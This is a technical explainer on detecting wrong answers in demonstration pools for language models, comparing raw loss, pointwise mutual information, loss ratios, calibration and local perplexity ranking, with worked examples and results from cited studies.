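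| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the whole answer | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.14 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 2.17 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 2.21 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 3.19 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 3.32 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | About 6.9 |

"Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, has the highest loss of the six. A filter that removes high-loss examples would drop it and keep "BMW". Several effects can produce a ranking like this.

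A model gives a high probability to text that people often write, whether or not it answers the question. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) note that generic replies such as "I don't know" often score well. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but "Canada" scored higher when the right answer was written as "U.S. of A.".

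Their results on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, show how strong this effect can be. When they replaced the question with a stock phrase, the option GPT-3 rated most probable was correct only 10% to 11% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The wrong options were evidently the more common strings. With the question restored, the 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 17.2%, still below guessing. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 33.2%, so the larger model made more use of the question but still had the problem. These figures use the probability of the whole answer. With the average per token, the two models scored 27.2% and 43.8%.

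Holtzman and colleagues' main explanation is that different wordings of the right answer compete for probability. If the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water, "whirlpool bath" is a good answer, but "bathtub" is a more obvious way to put it and takes most of the probability.

For example, a model might put 80% of its probability on the right answer, spread evenly over eight wordings, and 15% on a wrong answer that has only one wording. Each right wording then gets 10%. If each answer counts as one token, whichever right wording is in the pool has a loss of 2.30, so it scores worse than the wrong answer, which has a loss of 1.90, even though the right answer has far more total probability.

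Gekhman and colleagues' data suggest that this happens, though not very often. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. On average, the dataset's own answer never appeared for 64% of the questions, and no correct answer appeared in any wording for 56%. So for roughly 8% of the questions, the models produced the right answer but never in the dataset's wording.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, argue that competition explains less than Holtzman and colleagues thought. They point out that competition can't change which option scores highest if the probability left for all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Only 0.10 is left, so "whirlpool bath" would stay ahead even if all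 of it belonged to other ways of saying "puddle".

They applied this test to instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on each of three datasets. Moving more probability onto the listed options sometimes lowered accuracy, so removing competition isn't enough to make a model choose the right answer.

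The bound is convincing for multiple-choice tests, but a pool of free-text answers has no list of options to put in the prompt. The leftover probability is then usually large, so the bound rules out very little. Competition probably matters for answers with many possible wordings, but it can't explain the Volvo example, where the two correct wordings have a combined probability of little more than 1%.

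**Length and format.** Averaging over tokens dilutes an error that affects only one of them. This often happens with names. Once "Barney" is in place, "Stinson" is easy to predict, so a wrong name may cost something only at its first token. Suppose that this token is 55 times less probable than the right one, which adds 4 to the total loss, and that the answer's other tokens are as predictable as before. With the other values from the worked comparison, the results are:

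| Answer length | Penalty in the average loss | Right answer beats wrong one on the same question | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2.0 | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| 4 tokens | 1.0 | 92% | 0.67 |
| 10 tokens | 0.4 | 71% | 0.57 |

The same mistake is easy to detect in a two-token answer and nearly invisible in a sentence of ten.

Using the total loss instead of the average would avoid the dilution but bring back the bias against long answers. Neither method is always better. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests of the largest GPT-3, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a text, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easy part of the ARC science questions. In the Volvo example, "Volvo" is clearly more probable than "BMW Group" as a whole answer, but averaging gives "BMW Group" a slightly better score.

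Some kinds of token are also more predictable than others. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* measured five models on maths and science problems and found that they were more certain about punctuation, symbols and digits than about ordinary words. When a word took several tokens, they were more certain about the later pieces than about the first. These results come from text the models wrote themselves, but something similar probably holds for answers in a pool. If so, an answer with a lot of formatting, or with long words that break into several tokens, gets a lower average loss regardless of its content.

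The closer a wrong answer is to the truth, the less its likelihood drops, so "tissues" is harder to catch than "Earth". Gekhman and colleagues avoided drawing their wrong answers at random because most random ones would be trivially easy to rank below the truth. They note that if they had left "BMW" out of the list and compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines", all their scoring methods would have given much the same ranking.

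People who make honest mistakes don't pick answers at random either. An annotator who confuses the bus with the engine will write "BMW", the wrong answer to which the model assigns the highest likelihood.

A model that hasn't learned a fact has no basis for assigning a higher likelihood to the right answer than to a wrong one of the same kind. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. The models answered only about 21% correctly on average when they generated the most probable token at each step.

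If the model has no useful information about a question, the right name scores higher than a wrong name about half the time. If this is true of half the questions in a pool and the other half behave as in the worked comparison, the right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question 71% of the time instead of 92%. Missing knowledge should matter less for reading-comprehension pools such as SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer.

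If the model has learned something false, the penalty for the wrong answer is negative, so it scores better than the right one. Popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, are the clearest example.

### Errors by people and errors by models

The source of a mistake also affects how likely it looks. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 exam answers by high-school students with 224 solutions that language models wrote to the same 14 maths problems. It used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to measure how predictable each passage containing an error was. Predictability averaged 0.11 for the students' errors and 0.33 for the models'.

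Mao and colleagues based these figures on maximum token probabilities rather than the usual average likelihoods. After each step, they recorded the highest next-token probability the model gave to any token in the following step. Each passage's score is the largest of these values, so one predictable token is enough to give a passage in either group a high score. But ordinary perplexity and two other scoring models showed the same pattern.

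The students' mistakes seem to be surprising because of their reasoning, not because of untidy writing. When Mao and colleagues rewrote the students' steps in a standard style, the average fell further, to 0.06.

The comparison covers only passages with mistakes, so it doesn't establish that real human errors are easier to detect than the ones ChatGPT wrote for the noise experiments. If the students' correct steps are equally surprising to the model, likelihood won't distinguish their errors from the rest of what they wrote.

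The worst case is a pool in which people wrote the right answers and models wrote many of the wrong ones. The loss then depends partly on who wrote the answer, and this lowers it for many of the wrong answers. Researchers create roughly this situation whenever they corrupt a human-written dataset with ChatGPT.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this. Its benchmark has 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Nearly all the right answers come from texts of the period. Each question also has three to seven wrong answers, which are either factually wrong or in the wrong style for the date. Language models wrote many of these wrong answers. One way to score a model is to check whether it gives the right answer a higher probability per token than the wrong ones.

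The table gives results for questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence, and for questions about facts and inferences. Guessing would be right about 13% to 25% of the time, depending on how many wrong answers each question offers.

| Model | Missing phrase or sentence | Facts and inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | 36.2% | 34.4% |
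| Talkie 1930 13B, trained only on period text | 39.5% | 44.0% |

The two ordinary Qwen models scored below chance at filling in missing text, and having ten times as many parameters made almost no difference. Underwood and colleagues explain that these answers are long enough for style to determine their likelihood, and that a model trained on modern text assigns a higher likelihood to modern prose.

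The further training more than quadrupled the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on missing text but slightly lowered its accuracy on facts, which supports this explanation. The model evidently became better at recognising the style of the right answers without learning more about the period.

Underwood and colleagues also warn that models may assign especially high likelihoods to wrong answers they wrote themselves. Two other models, gpt-oss:20b and mistral-small:24b, wrote many of the wrong answers in the study. So it makes sense not to score a pool of answers with a model that helped write it, but the Qwen results suggest that switching to another modern model won't remove the bias.

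Most demonstration pools are an easier case than this, because their answers are often only a few words long, which leaves less room for differences in style, and few contain Victorian prose. The results matter most for pools of long answers from mixed sources, where a likelihood cut-off could discard careful human answers and keep fluent machine-written errors.

### Which causes a better score could remove

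Differences in difficulty are the most promising thing to correct for, because they cause much of the overlap and have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Someone screening a pool can reduce their effect by comparing each example with similar ones. But a correction that depends only on the question changes the scores of all its answers by the same amount, so any wrong answer that outscored the right one still does. Even a perfect correction would therefore only raise the AUROC to about the rate at which right answers outscore wrong ones to the same question. That rate is 92% in the worked comparison, and probably nearer 65% for a small model on ARC-Challenge.

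Overcoming that limit requires a correction that also depends on the answer, such as dividing by the answer's unconditional loss, which reflects how common the answer is as a string. This should help with generic replies and, to some extent, with unusual wordings and predictable formatting. It will probably help less with plausible errors, because a question about organs also makes the wrong answer "tissues" easier to predict.

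Rearranging a model's probabilities won't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. A larger model might have learned it, or a supporting passage could provide it.

Falsehoods the model has learned are the most serious case. Suppose in the worked comparison the model prefers the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, so that the penalty there is −1 instead of 1. The right answer then scores higher than the wrong answer to the same question 75% of the time. Removing all the other variation would raise this only to 80%, because the wrong answer would still score higher on that fifth of the questions.

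Not every wrong preference is a falsehood in this sense. In the Volvo example, a classifier trained on Gemma's hidden states ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so the model contained better information than its probabilities suggested. Prompting it to judge an answer may recover some of this information. But if the model has learned the wrong fact, its likelihoods will favour annotators who make the same mistake, and correcting that requires evidence from outside the model.

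## Correcting for how common the answer is

Common strings such as "USA" have a fairly low loss after almost any question. To correct for this, one can measure how much the question raises an answer's probability instead of the probability itself.

Take two possible answers to the same question, with made-up losses:

| Answer | Loss given the question | Loss without it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
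| Right but rare | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| Wrong but common | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

The wrong answer has a slightly lower raw loss, but it was fairly predictable even without the question. Adding the question makes each of its tokens only about 3.3 times more probable on average (e to the power 1.2), compared with about 20 times for the right answer. The right answer therefore scores better on both the difference, where higher is better, and the ratio, where lower is better.

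### Three forms of the correction

The simplest form is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y)

The difference log p(y|x) − log p(y) is positive if the question makes the answer more probable and negative if the question makes it less probable. Dividing this difference by the number of tokens in the answer gives L(y) − L(y|x), the difference in the table.

Holtzman and colleagues point out that PMI also equals log P(x|y) − log P(x). For a fixed question, P(x) is the same for every answer, so PMI ranks answers by how probable each one makes the question. "I don't know" scores badly because it could follow almost any question.

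Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) is the counterpart of PMI for a particular family of models, called V, and counts only the information those models can use. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) introduced it in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* to measure how hard individual examples are. They illustrate the idea with an encrypted film review. It contains as much information as the original about whether the reviewer liked the film, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use that information.

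To compute it, they fine-tune two copies of a model such as BERT, an older text model from Google. One copy, g′, learns to predict labels from inputs. The other, g, gets an empty input (∅) every time, so all it can learn is how frequent each label is. The score, in bits, is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

This is PMI with both probabilities taken from models fitted to the dataset, so the baseline is how common a label is in that dataset rather than on the web.

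Fine-tuning a large model twice takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fine-tuning with two prompts to the same unmodified model. One prompt contains a few inputs with their labels, followed by the input to score. The other contains the labels with the inputs left blank. The score is again the difference between the label's log-probabilities under the two prompts.

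One problem with applying this to a pool of demonstrations is that the examples in the prompts might themselves be wrong. The choice of examples also matters more than the researchers suggest. They call the scores stable partly because the average score didn't change significantly from one set of examples to another, but a filter depends on the scores of individual items, which can change even when the average doesn't. Scores from different sets of examples had an average correlation of 0.55, and 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. By comparison, when Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT four times on one dataset, the scores correlated at about 0.88.

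Liang and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. Their score is the answer loss over the unconditional loss, a ratio that some methods for choosing training data also use. Both losses are averages over the same T tokens, so T cancels:

L(y|x) / L(y) = log P(y|x) / log P(y) = 1 − PMI(x, y) / (−log P(y))

The ratio is the share of the answer's unconditional loss that remains once the model has the question. A ratio of 0.40 means the question removed 60% of that loss. The ratio is above 1 exactly when PMI is negative, so either one shows whether the question helped.

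Liang and colleagues expect a right answer to have a lower ratio than a wrong answer to the same question, but they don't prove this, and exceptions are easy to construct.

### When the difference and the ratio disagree

The two scores can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. The losses here are again made up:

| Question | Answer | Loss given the question | Loss without it | Difference | Ratio |
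|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many sperm does it take to fertilize an egg? | "1" (right) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| | "zygote" (wrong) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Who is the mother in *How I Met Your Mother*? | "Tracy McConnell" (right) | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 0.34 |
| | "Robin" (wrong) | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.30 |

For the sperm question, the ratio favours the right answer, "1", while the difference favours "zygote". A loss can't fall below zero, so the difference can't exceed the answer's starting loss. For "1", the difference could be at most 2.0, even if the model were certain of it. "Zygote" is a rare word closely related to eggs and sperm, so its loss falls by 4.0, but it remains a very unlikely answer.

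For the television question, only the difference in loss favours the right answer, "Tracy McConnell". Including the question reduces the loss by 66% for "Tracy McConnell" and 70% for "Robin", so the ratio narrowly favours "Robin", even though the loss for "Tracy McConnell" falls by far more in absolute terms.

The difference is therefore biased towards rare answers, which is a serious drawback in a pool where many right answers are numbers or single common words. The ratio avoids this bias but is more sensitive to errors for common answers, because it divides by a small number. If an answer has losses of 0.3 and 1.0, underestimating the second by 0.3 raises the ratio from 0.30 to 0.43. With losses of 1.8 and 6.0, the same error raises it only from 0.30 to 0.32. Liang and colleagues don't compare the two measures, so we don't know which detects noisy demonstrations better. A comparison on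 a verified sample would be easy, since both use the same two losses.

### Measuring how common an answer is

Both scores depend on a good estimate of P(y), which is hard to get. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates "vary wildly", because GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't learn to predict excerpts with nothing before them and many possible answers are extremely rare on the web.

Their solution is to score the answer after a short generic phrase instead of with no preceding text. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the phrase is "? the answer is:". For COPA, which asks about causes and effects, it can be just "because". They would score "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because" and again after "because" alone, then compare the two probabilities.

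For a pool in the usual template, the equivalent is to score each answer after a bare "Answer:". Liang and colleagues define L(y) with no preceding text. That is probably worse, because part of the loss then comes from how unlikely a short answer is at the start of a document. The correction would attribute the drop in that part of the loss to the question, when the word "Answer:" alone could have caused it.

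Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on multiple-choice questions. The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 model. The model's answer is the option with the best score, and every score uses the probability of the whole option.

| Dataset | Guessing | Option's probability after the generic phrase | Option's probability given the question | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
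| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| COPA | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |

The correction raised the score by 25 points on OpenBookQA but lowered it by 10 on ARC-Easy. The column for the generic phrase suggests that the effect depends on how often the options that are common as strings are right. On OpenBookQA they are usually wrong, so removing the effect of commonness helps. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag they are right more often than chance, so the correction removes useful information. COPA doesn't quite fit this pattern, since it gained 4 points although its common options were right slightly more often than chance.

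Someone screening a pool can check which case applies by comparing the average L(y) of the clean and noisy answers in a verified sample. If the noisy answers are more predictable as bare strings, as when annotators fall back on famous names, the correction should help. If they are less predictable, it may do harm. If the groups don't differ, commonness only adds scatter to the raw loss, and removing it should help a little.

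### Finding wrong labels in a fixed set

Scores of this kind work best when every answer comes from a short list of labels. In *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, Duersch and Catanach (2019) tested one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 correctly labelled images, then gave random labels to half of 10,000 new images. Some random labels happened to be right, so 4,479 of the 10,000 labels were wrong and 5,521 were right.

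The score is log₂(p / 0.1), where p is the probability the network gave the label and 0.1 is the probability of guessing the digit without looking. An MNIST image of a 0 scored −7.11 bits with the wrong label "3" and 3.25 bits with the right label. The score was negative for 99.15% of the wrong labels and only 1.1% of the right ones. Among images with their original labels, the two with the lowest scores seem to be mislabeled in MNIST itself. The highest-scoring wrong labels were mostly on images that looked somewhat like the digit on the label.

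The correction did not contribute to this very good result, because the baseline is 1/10 for every digit and dividing by it leaves the ranking unchanged. A negative score means only that the network gave the label a probability below 0.1. The experiment shows that raw probability is enough when a model is very accurate and has learned from clean labels.

Yang and Weng (2025), in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, didn't need clean labels. They compressed each MNIST image into a short list of numbers and used its neighbours to estimate its contribution to the mutual information. In effect, the method finds the distance from an image within which a fixed number of others share its label, then counts all the images within that distance. A 7 labelled "1" is surrounded by other 7s, so the count is high and the score is low.

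Yang and Weng report that when 5% of the labels were wrong, the mislabelled images consistently had negative scores. Training a simple classifier on the highest-scoring images instead of a random selection raised its accuracy by up to 15%. However, they don't give an AUROC, and MNIST is one of the easiest datasets for this kind of test.

Wrong labels are harder to identify in language datasets, because a very low score can also mean that the label is right but the model finds the example hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the ten lowest-scoring test examples in SNLI, where pairs of sentences are labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, "The woman is not laughing" is labelled as following from a description of a woman laughing. That label is clearly wrong, and the example scored −7.9 bits. But another example, in which women "playing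 ping pong" is correctly labelled as following from women enjoying table tennis, scored even lower, at −8.7 bits, presumably because BERT hadn't connected the two names. The researchers don't report how often very low scores come from wrong labels and how often from hard examples.

Lu and colleagues accidentally tested such examples in a prompt. They guessed that hard examples would make the most useful demonstrations, so they gave GPT-3 the lowest-scoring training example for each label. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on SNLI and a similar dataset, but fell from 75.7% to 72.3% on CoLA, a set of sentences labeled for grammaticality. They then judged that both CoLA examples were mislabeled. One was "John wrote books", which was labeled unacceptable.

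### Common labels and calibration

If some labels are much more frequent than others, the correction changes the ranking. Suppose 10% of messages are spam, and a classifier gives a particular message a 0.3 probability of being spam. The raw probabilities rank "legitimate" (0.7) above "spam" (0.3), but PMI reverses the order. PMI for "spam" is log₂(0.3/0.1) = 1.6 bits, which counts in that label's favour because the message is three times as likely to be spam as a random one. PMI for "legitimate" is log₂(0.7/0.9) = −0.4 bits, which counts against that label.

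But if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, 70% of such messages are legitimate, and the negative PMI score is misleading. PMI measures whether the message supports the label, not whether the label is probably right. Where probabilities can be made accurate, the raw probability is a better guide to whether the label is right.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Calibration means adjusting a model's confidence so that labels with, say, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The paper uses 19 datasets of text and tables with fixed labels. Simple rules assigned the labels, such as counting any film review that contains "pleasant" as positive, and between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. These errors are more realistic than random swaps.

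Without calibration, the detectors removed too many examples with rare labels. In a spam dataset, the five messages ranked most suspicious were all labeled "spam", although three of them really were spam. After calibration, the detectors removed examples with rare and common labels at about the same rate, and the messages ranked most suspicious included real spam mislabeled "legitimate". Calibration also improved the classifiers trained on the filtered data for all four detectors. It started to help with only a few dozen examples.

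Chibane and colleagues also tried shifting the confidences so that every label had the same average, which is closer to correcting for how common a label is. This shift made little or no difference.

### Why free-text answers are harder

With a fixed set of labels, we can estimate P(y) by counting how often each label appears. Most free-text answers appear only once in a pool, so the estimate has to come from a language model and has the difficulties that Holtzman and colleagues describe. Calibration is also harder, because an answer like "Tracy McConnell" appears too rarely for anyone to check how often it is right when the model gives it a probability of 0.3.

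Fixed labels also share a total probability of 1. If a digit classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.95, the other nine share the remaining 0.05, so no wrong label can score above log₂(0.05/0.1) = −1 bit. In free text, a wrong answer can score well above zero. Suppose a question about a streaming service raises the probability of "Tidal" to 0.8 and that of "Spotify" from 0.00001 to 0.05. "Spotify" is wrong and far less probable than "Tidal", but its PMI is more than 12 bits. A cut-off of zero may still catch an answer from an unrelated task, but it does not work for plausible errors.

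Ethayarajh and colleagues left open-ended text to future work and suggested that it might require reducing the possible outputs to a manageable list. Lu and colleagues used a language model but replaced each label with a number, so that every answer was a single token. So neither study tests the kind of answer found in most question-answering pools.

### What the correction leaves

A plausible wrong answer also becomes more probable when the model has the question. Here are made-up losses for the three answers to the question about the smallest unit of the organ:

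| Answer | Loss given the question | Loss without it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cells" (clean) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| "Earth" (irrelevant noise) | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 1.10 |
| "Tissues" (relevant noise) | 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 0.19 |

All three scores show that "Earth" is wrong. The raw loss also correctly ranks "Cells" above "tissues", but both corrections reverse the order. "Tissues" is rarer in this example, so the question can reduce its loss by more. The corrections can therefore create errors as well as fix them, and the risk is greatest for relevant noise, where the raw losses are already close.

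It isn't clear how often this happens in real pools. Liang and colleagues found that clean and noisy examples from Natural Questions had well-separated ratios within a single topic, such as people or dates. They show this with histograms and don't report an AUROC for the ratio alone. Their reported gains over the raw loss come from combining the ratio with a further correction for the question, so the ratio could account for most of the gain or very little of it.

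They added that further correction because ratios from different topics aren't comparable. With Gemma-2B, clean answers that were dates had clearly higher ratios on average than clean answers that were sports teams, and their ratios overlapped more with those of noisy sports teams. A single cut-off for both topics would throw out correct dates.

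## Correcting for how hard the question is

A correct date looks suspicious only when a filter compares it with answers that are easier to predict. Two methods try to make the comparison fairer. Gao and colleagues compare each example with similar examples from the pool, while Liang and colleagues compare each example's answer with other answers to the same question.

### Local perplexity ranking

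Gao and colleagues' method, local perplexity ranking, checks the demonstrations that a selection method such as TopK has already picked. For each one, called the candidate, it takes four steps:

1. Find the four examples in the pool most similar to the candidate, using vectors from BERT.
2. Compute the perplexity of all five examples, question and answer together, and rank them from lowest to highest.
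3. Keep the candidate if it is in the better half of the ranking.
4. Otherwise, replace it with the most similar neighbour that is in the better half.

A candidate is in the worse half if its rank divided by the number of examples is at least 0.5. With five examples, rank 3 gives 0.6, so only ranks 1 and 2 fall outside the worse half.

Here is one cluster, with made-up similarities and perplexities:

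| Role | Question | Answer | Similarity to candidate | Perplexity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | What is considered the smallest unit of the organ? | "Earth" (wrong) | – | 14.5 | 4 |
| Neighbour | What do groups of similar cells form? | "Tissues" | 0.93 | 12.6 | 3 |
| Neighbour | What is the basic unit of life? | "The cell" | 0.90 | 11.2 | 2 |
| Neighbour | Which organ pumps blood? | "The heart" | 0.84 | 10.1 | 1 |
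| Neighbour | Which part of a cell makes proteins? | "Ribosomes" | 0.81 | 15.8 | 5 |

The candidate has rank 4, so the method replaces it. The closest neighbour, "Tissues", is also in the worse half, so the method skips it and takes "The cell". The prompt then contains a right answer to a closely related question. A maths example with a right answer and a perplexity of 25 would rank worse than all five of these across the whole pool, but here the method compares it only with other maths examples.

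If the candidate had its correct answer, "Cells", and a perplexity of 13.1, it would still have rank 4, and the method would still replace it. In a clean pool, where a candidate is equally likely to have any of the five ranks, the method makes this kind of false alarm for about 60% of candidates. These false alarms do little harm, because the replacement is usually a similar question with a correct answer. But they show that local ranking just selects the more predictable examples in each small group, rather than identifying the noisy ones.

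### What the ranking assumes

Gao and colleagues make two assumptions: that most answers in the pool are clean, and that similar examples have about the same inherent perplexity.

A short calculation shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose the ranking is perfect, so that every right answer in a cluster has a lower perplexity than every wrong one, and that errors fall at random. The final demonstration always has rank 1 or 2. It is therefore right if at least two of the five answers are right, and wrong if none are. If exactly one is right, the final demonstration is wrong half the time. When a share p of the pool is noisy, the chance of ending up with a wrong answer is

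p⁵ + ½ × 5p⁴(1 − p)

This comes to 5% when 40% of the pool is noisy, 21% at 60%, 53% at 80% and 75% at 90%. So a perfect ranking would still help a lot in a pool where wrong answers are a modest majority, and its results would worsen gradually as noise increases rather than fail at 50%.

The second assumption is probably the weaker one, because similar questions can easily differ in difficulty. "Who wrote this novel?" and "Was this novel published before 1900?" are about the same book, but the second has only two possible answers. In the earlier worked comparison, a right answer scored better than a wrong one 67% of the time when the questions were unrelated and 92% of the time when the question was the same. The figure is 73% if neighbours share half of the variance in difficulty and 80% if they share four-fifths.

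The method does not require whole-text perplexity. Ranking the neighbours by answer loss instead would at least keep the wording of the questions out of the comparison.

### Results for local ranking

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The table gives results for TopK selection with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The metric for the first four datasets is exact match. For GeoQuery and NL2Bash, whose answers are code, it is BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference answer.

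| Dataset | Clean pool: no filter → local ranking | 60% irrelevant noise | 60% relevant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.25 → 19.19 | 5.90 → 9.64 | 8.50 → 11.98 |
| WebQuestions | 30.16 → 29.24 | 8.00 → 14.54 | 18.88 → 21.28 |
| SQuAD | 56.97 → 57.27 | 29.10 → 41.30 | 41.37 → 48.37 |
| SciQ | 68.62 → 70.06 | 29.31 → 48.06 | 49.47 → 56.32 |
| GeoQuery | 44.17 → 43.32 | 9.96 → 24.39 | 34.90 → 37.74 |
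| NL2Bash | 35.71 → 33.92 | 9.95 → 23.47 | 27.48 → 29.49 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 18.75 points on SciQ, which recovers a little under half of the loss caused by noise. Gains are consistently smaller with relevant noise. The method makes little difference on clean pools, as expected if most false alarms are harmless.

These scores also give a rough idea of how much noise the ranking removes. Averaged over the four question-answering datasets, an unfiltered pool with 40% irrelevant noise scored 28.3. A pool with 60% irrelevant noise scored about 28 after local ranking. The ranking therefore helped about as much as cutting the noise from 60% to 40% would have done. Interpolating between the other unfiltered scores in the same way gives:

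| Actual noise | Equivalent after ranking, irrelevant noise | Equivalent after ranking, relevant noise | With a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 9% | under 1% |
| 40% | 22% | 25% | 5% |
| 60% | 40% | 44% | 21% |

These estimates are based on final scores, not counts of wrong answers. They suggest that local ranking removes a useful share of the noise but still falls far short of a perfect ranking.

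The method helps less as noise increases. On the same four datasets with TopK, the average gain under irrelevant noise falls from about 10 points at 60% noise to 3.6 at 70%, and to under 1 at 80% and 90%. Under relevant noise it falls more slowly, from 4.9 points at 60% to 1.5 at 90%. When 80% of answers are wrong, nearly three-quarters of clusters contain at most one right answer, so there is often no correct demonstration to switch to.

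Local ranking also helps smaller models less. With 60% irrelevant noise, it raised the average score of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, from 7.68 to 12.91, that of OPT-2.7B from 7.01 to 9.02, and that of OPT-1.3B from 5.95 to 6.41. The noise lowered smaller models' scores less, but this explains only part of the difference, because the ranking recovered 33% of the loss for the largest model and 6% for the smallest.

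Gao and colleagues suggest that a small model can't measure how similar two examples are. That seems unlikely, since in their set-up BERT finds the neighbours, whichever model answers the questions. A simpler explanation is that the small models know fewer of the answers, so whether an answer is right affects their perplexities less.

The choice of similarity measure affects the results more than the number of neighbours or the cut-off. The gains level off as the number of neighbours rises from two to six, and a cut-off of 75% still helps, though lower cut-offs do better in very noisy pools. When Gao and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, the TopK score at 60% irrelevant noise fell from 48.06 to 38.90 on SciQ and rose from 24.39 to 32.76 on GeoQuery. Both versions still scored higher than TopK with no filter.

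For classification, they drop perplexity and check whether the candidate has the same label as its neighbours. This helped TopK on two datasets, but it is evidence for comparing neighbours, as Yang and Weng did with digits, not for using likelihood.

The most direct test of the local comparison is against a global ranking, which takes the lowest-perplexity examples from about 100 candidates. Averaged over the four question-answering datasets and three selection methods, the scores were:

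| Pool | Global ranking | Local ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.74 | 42.97 |
| 20% irrelevant noise | 39.68 | 40.76 |
| 40% irrelevant noise | 35.49 | 35.28 |
| 60% irrelevant noise | 30.17 | 27.86 |
| 20% relevant noise | 39.99 | 41.83 |
| 40% relevant noise | 37.85 | 39.12 |
| 60% relevant noise | 32.63 | 34.31 |

Local ranking does better except at 40% and 60% irrelevant noise. With 60% noise, 100 candidates still include about 40 right answers, while a cluster of five may have none. Irrelevant answers are also so improbable that they often stand out even when the questions compared differ in difficulty. For plausible errors, comparing questions of similar difficulty helps more than having more candidates to choose from. Local ranking also takes 0.57 hours instead of 3.05 because it scores fewer examples.

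The advantage is small, though, at less than 2.5 points everywhere. If differences in difficulty cause most of the overlap, one might expect correcting for them to help more. BERT's neighbours are probably only a rough match for difficulty.

### Comparing an answer with substitutes

Liang and colleagues start from the loss ratio. To check whether ratios are comparable across topics, they had GPT-4 sort the Natural Questions training set by topic, then plotted the ratios of clean and noisy examples for several pairs of topics.

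Questions about locations and people had similar ratios with Gemma-2B, as did questions about dates and people with GPT-Neo-2.7B. The ratios for bands and numbers differed with GPT-Neo-2.7B, as did those for the dates and sports teams mentioned earlier. A separate cut-off for each topic might help, but someone would have to choose the topics and set the cut-offs again for each model.

Their solution is to estimate a baseline for each question. They pair the question with 50 substitute answers, compute the loss ratio of each, and take the average. The Sample Cleanliness Score divides this baseline by the loss ratio of the given answer:

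Score(x, y) = average ratio of the substitutes / ratio of the given answer

A high score means that the given answer fits the question much better than the substitutes do. Here is an example with made-up ratios:

| Question about | Given answer | Loss ratio | Average ratio of substitutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sports team | Right | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| A sports team | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
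| A date | Right | 0.55 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| A date | Wrong | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The wrong sports team has a lower loss ratio than the right date, so no cut-off on the ratio alone sorts all four answers correctly, but a cut-off of 1.8 on the score does.

The substitutes come from other answers in the pool or from answers in different datasets. Liang and colleagues draw them at random and discard any longer than the longest answer in the pool. To save computation, they use the same 50 for every question in a dataset. The model still has to score 51 answers after each question instead of one, which is manageable for short answers but would take a lot of computation in a large pool.

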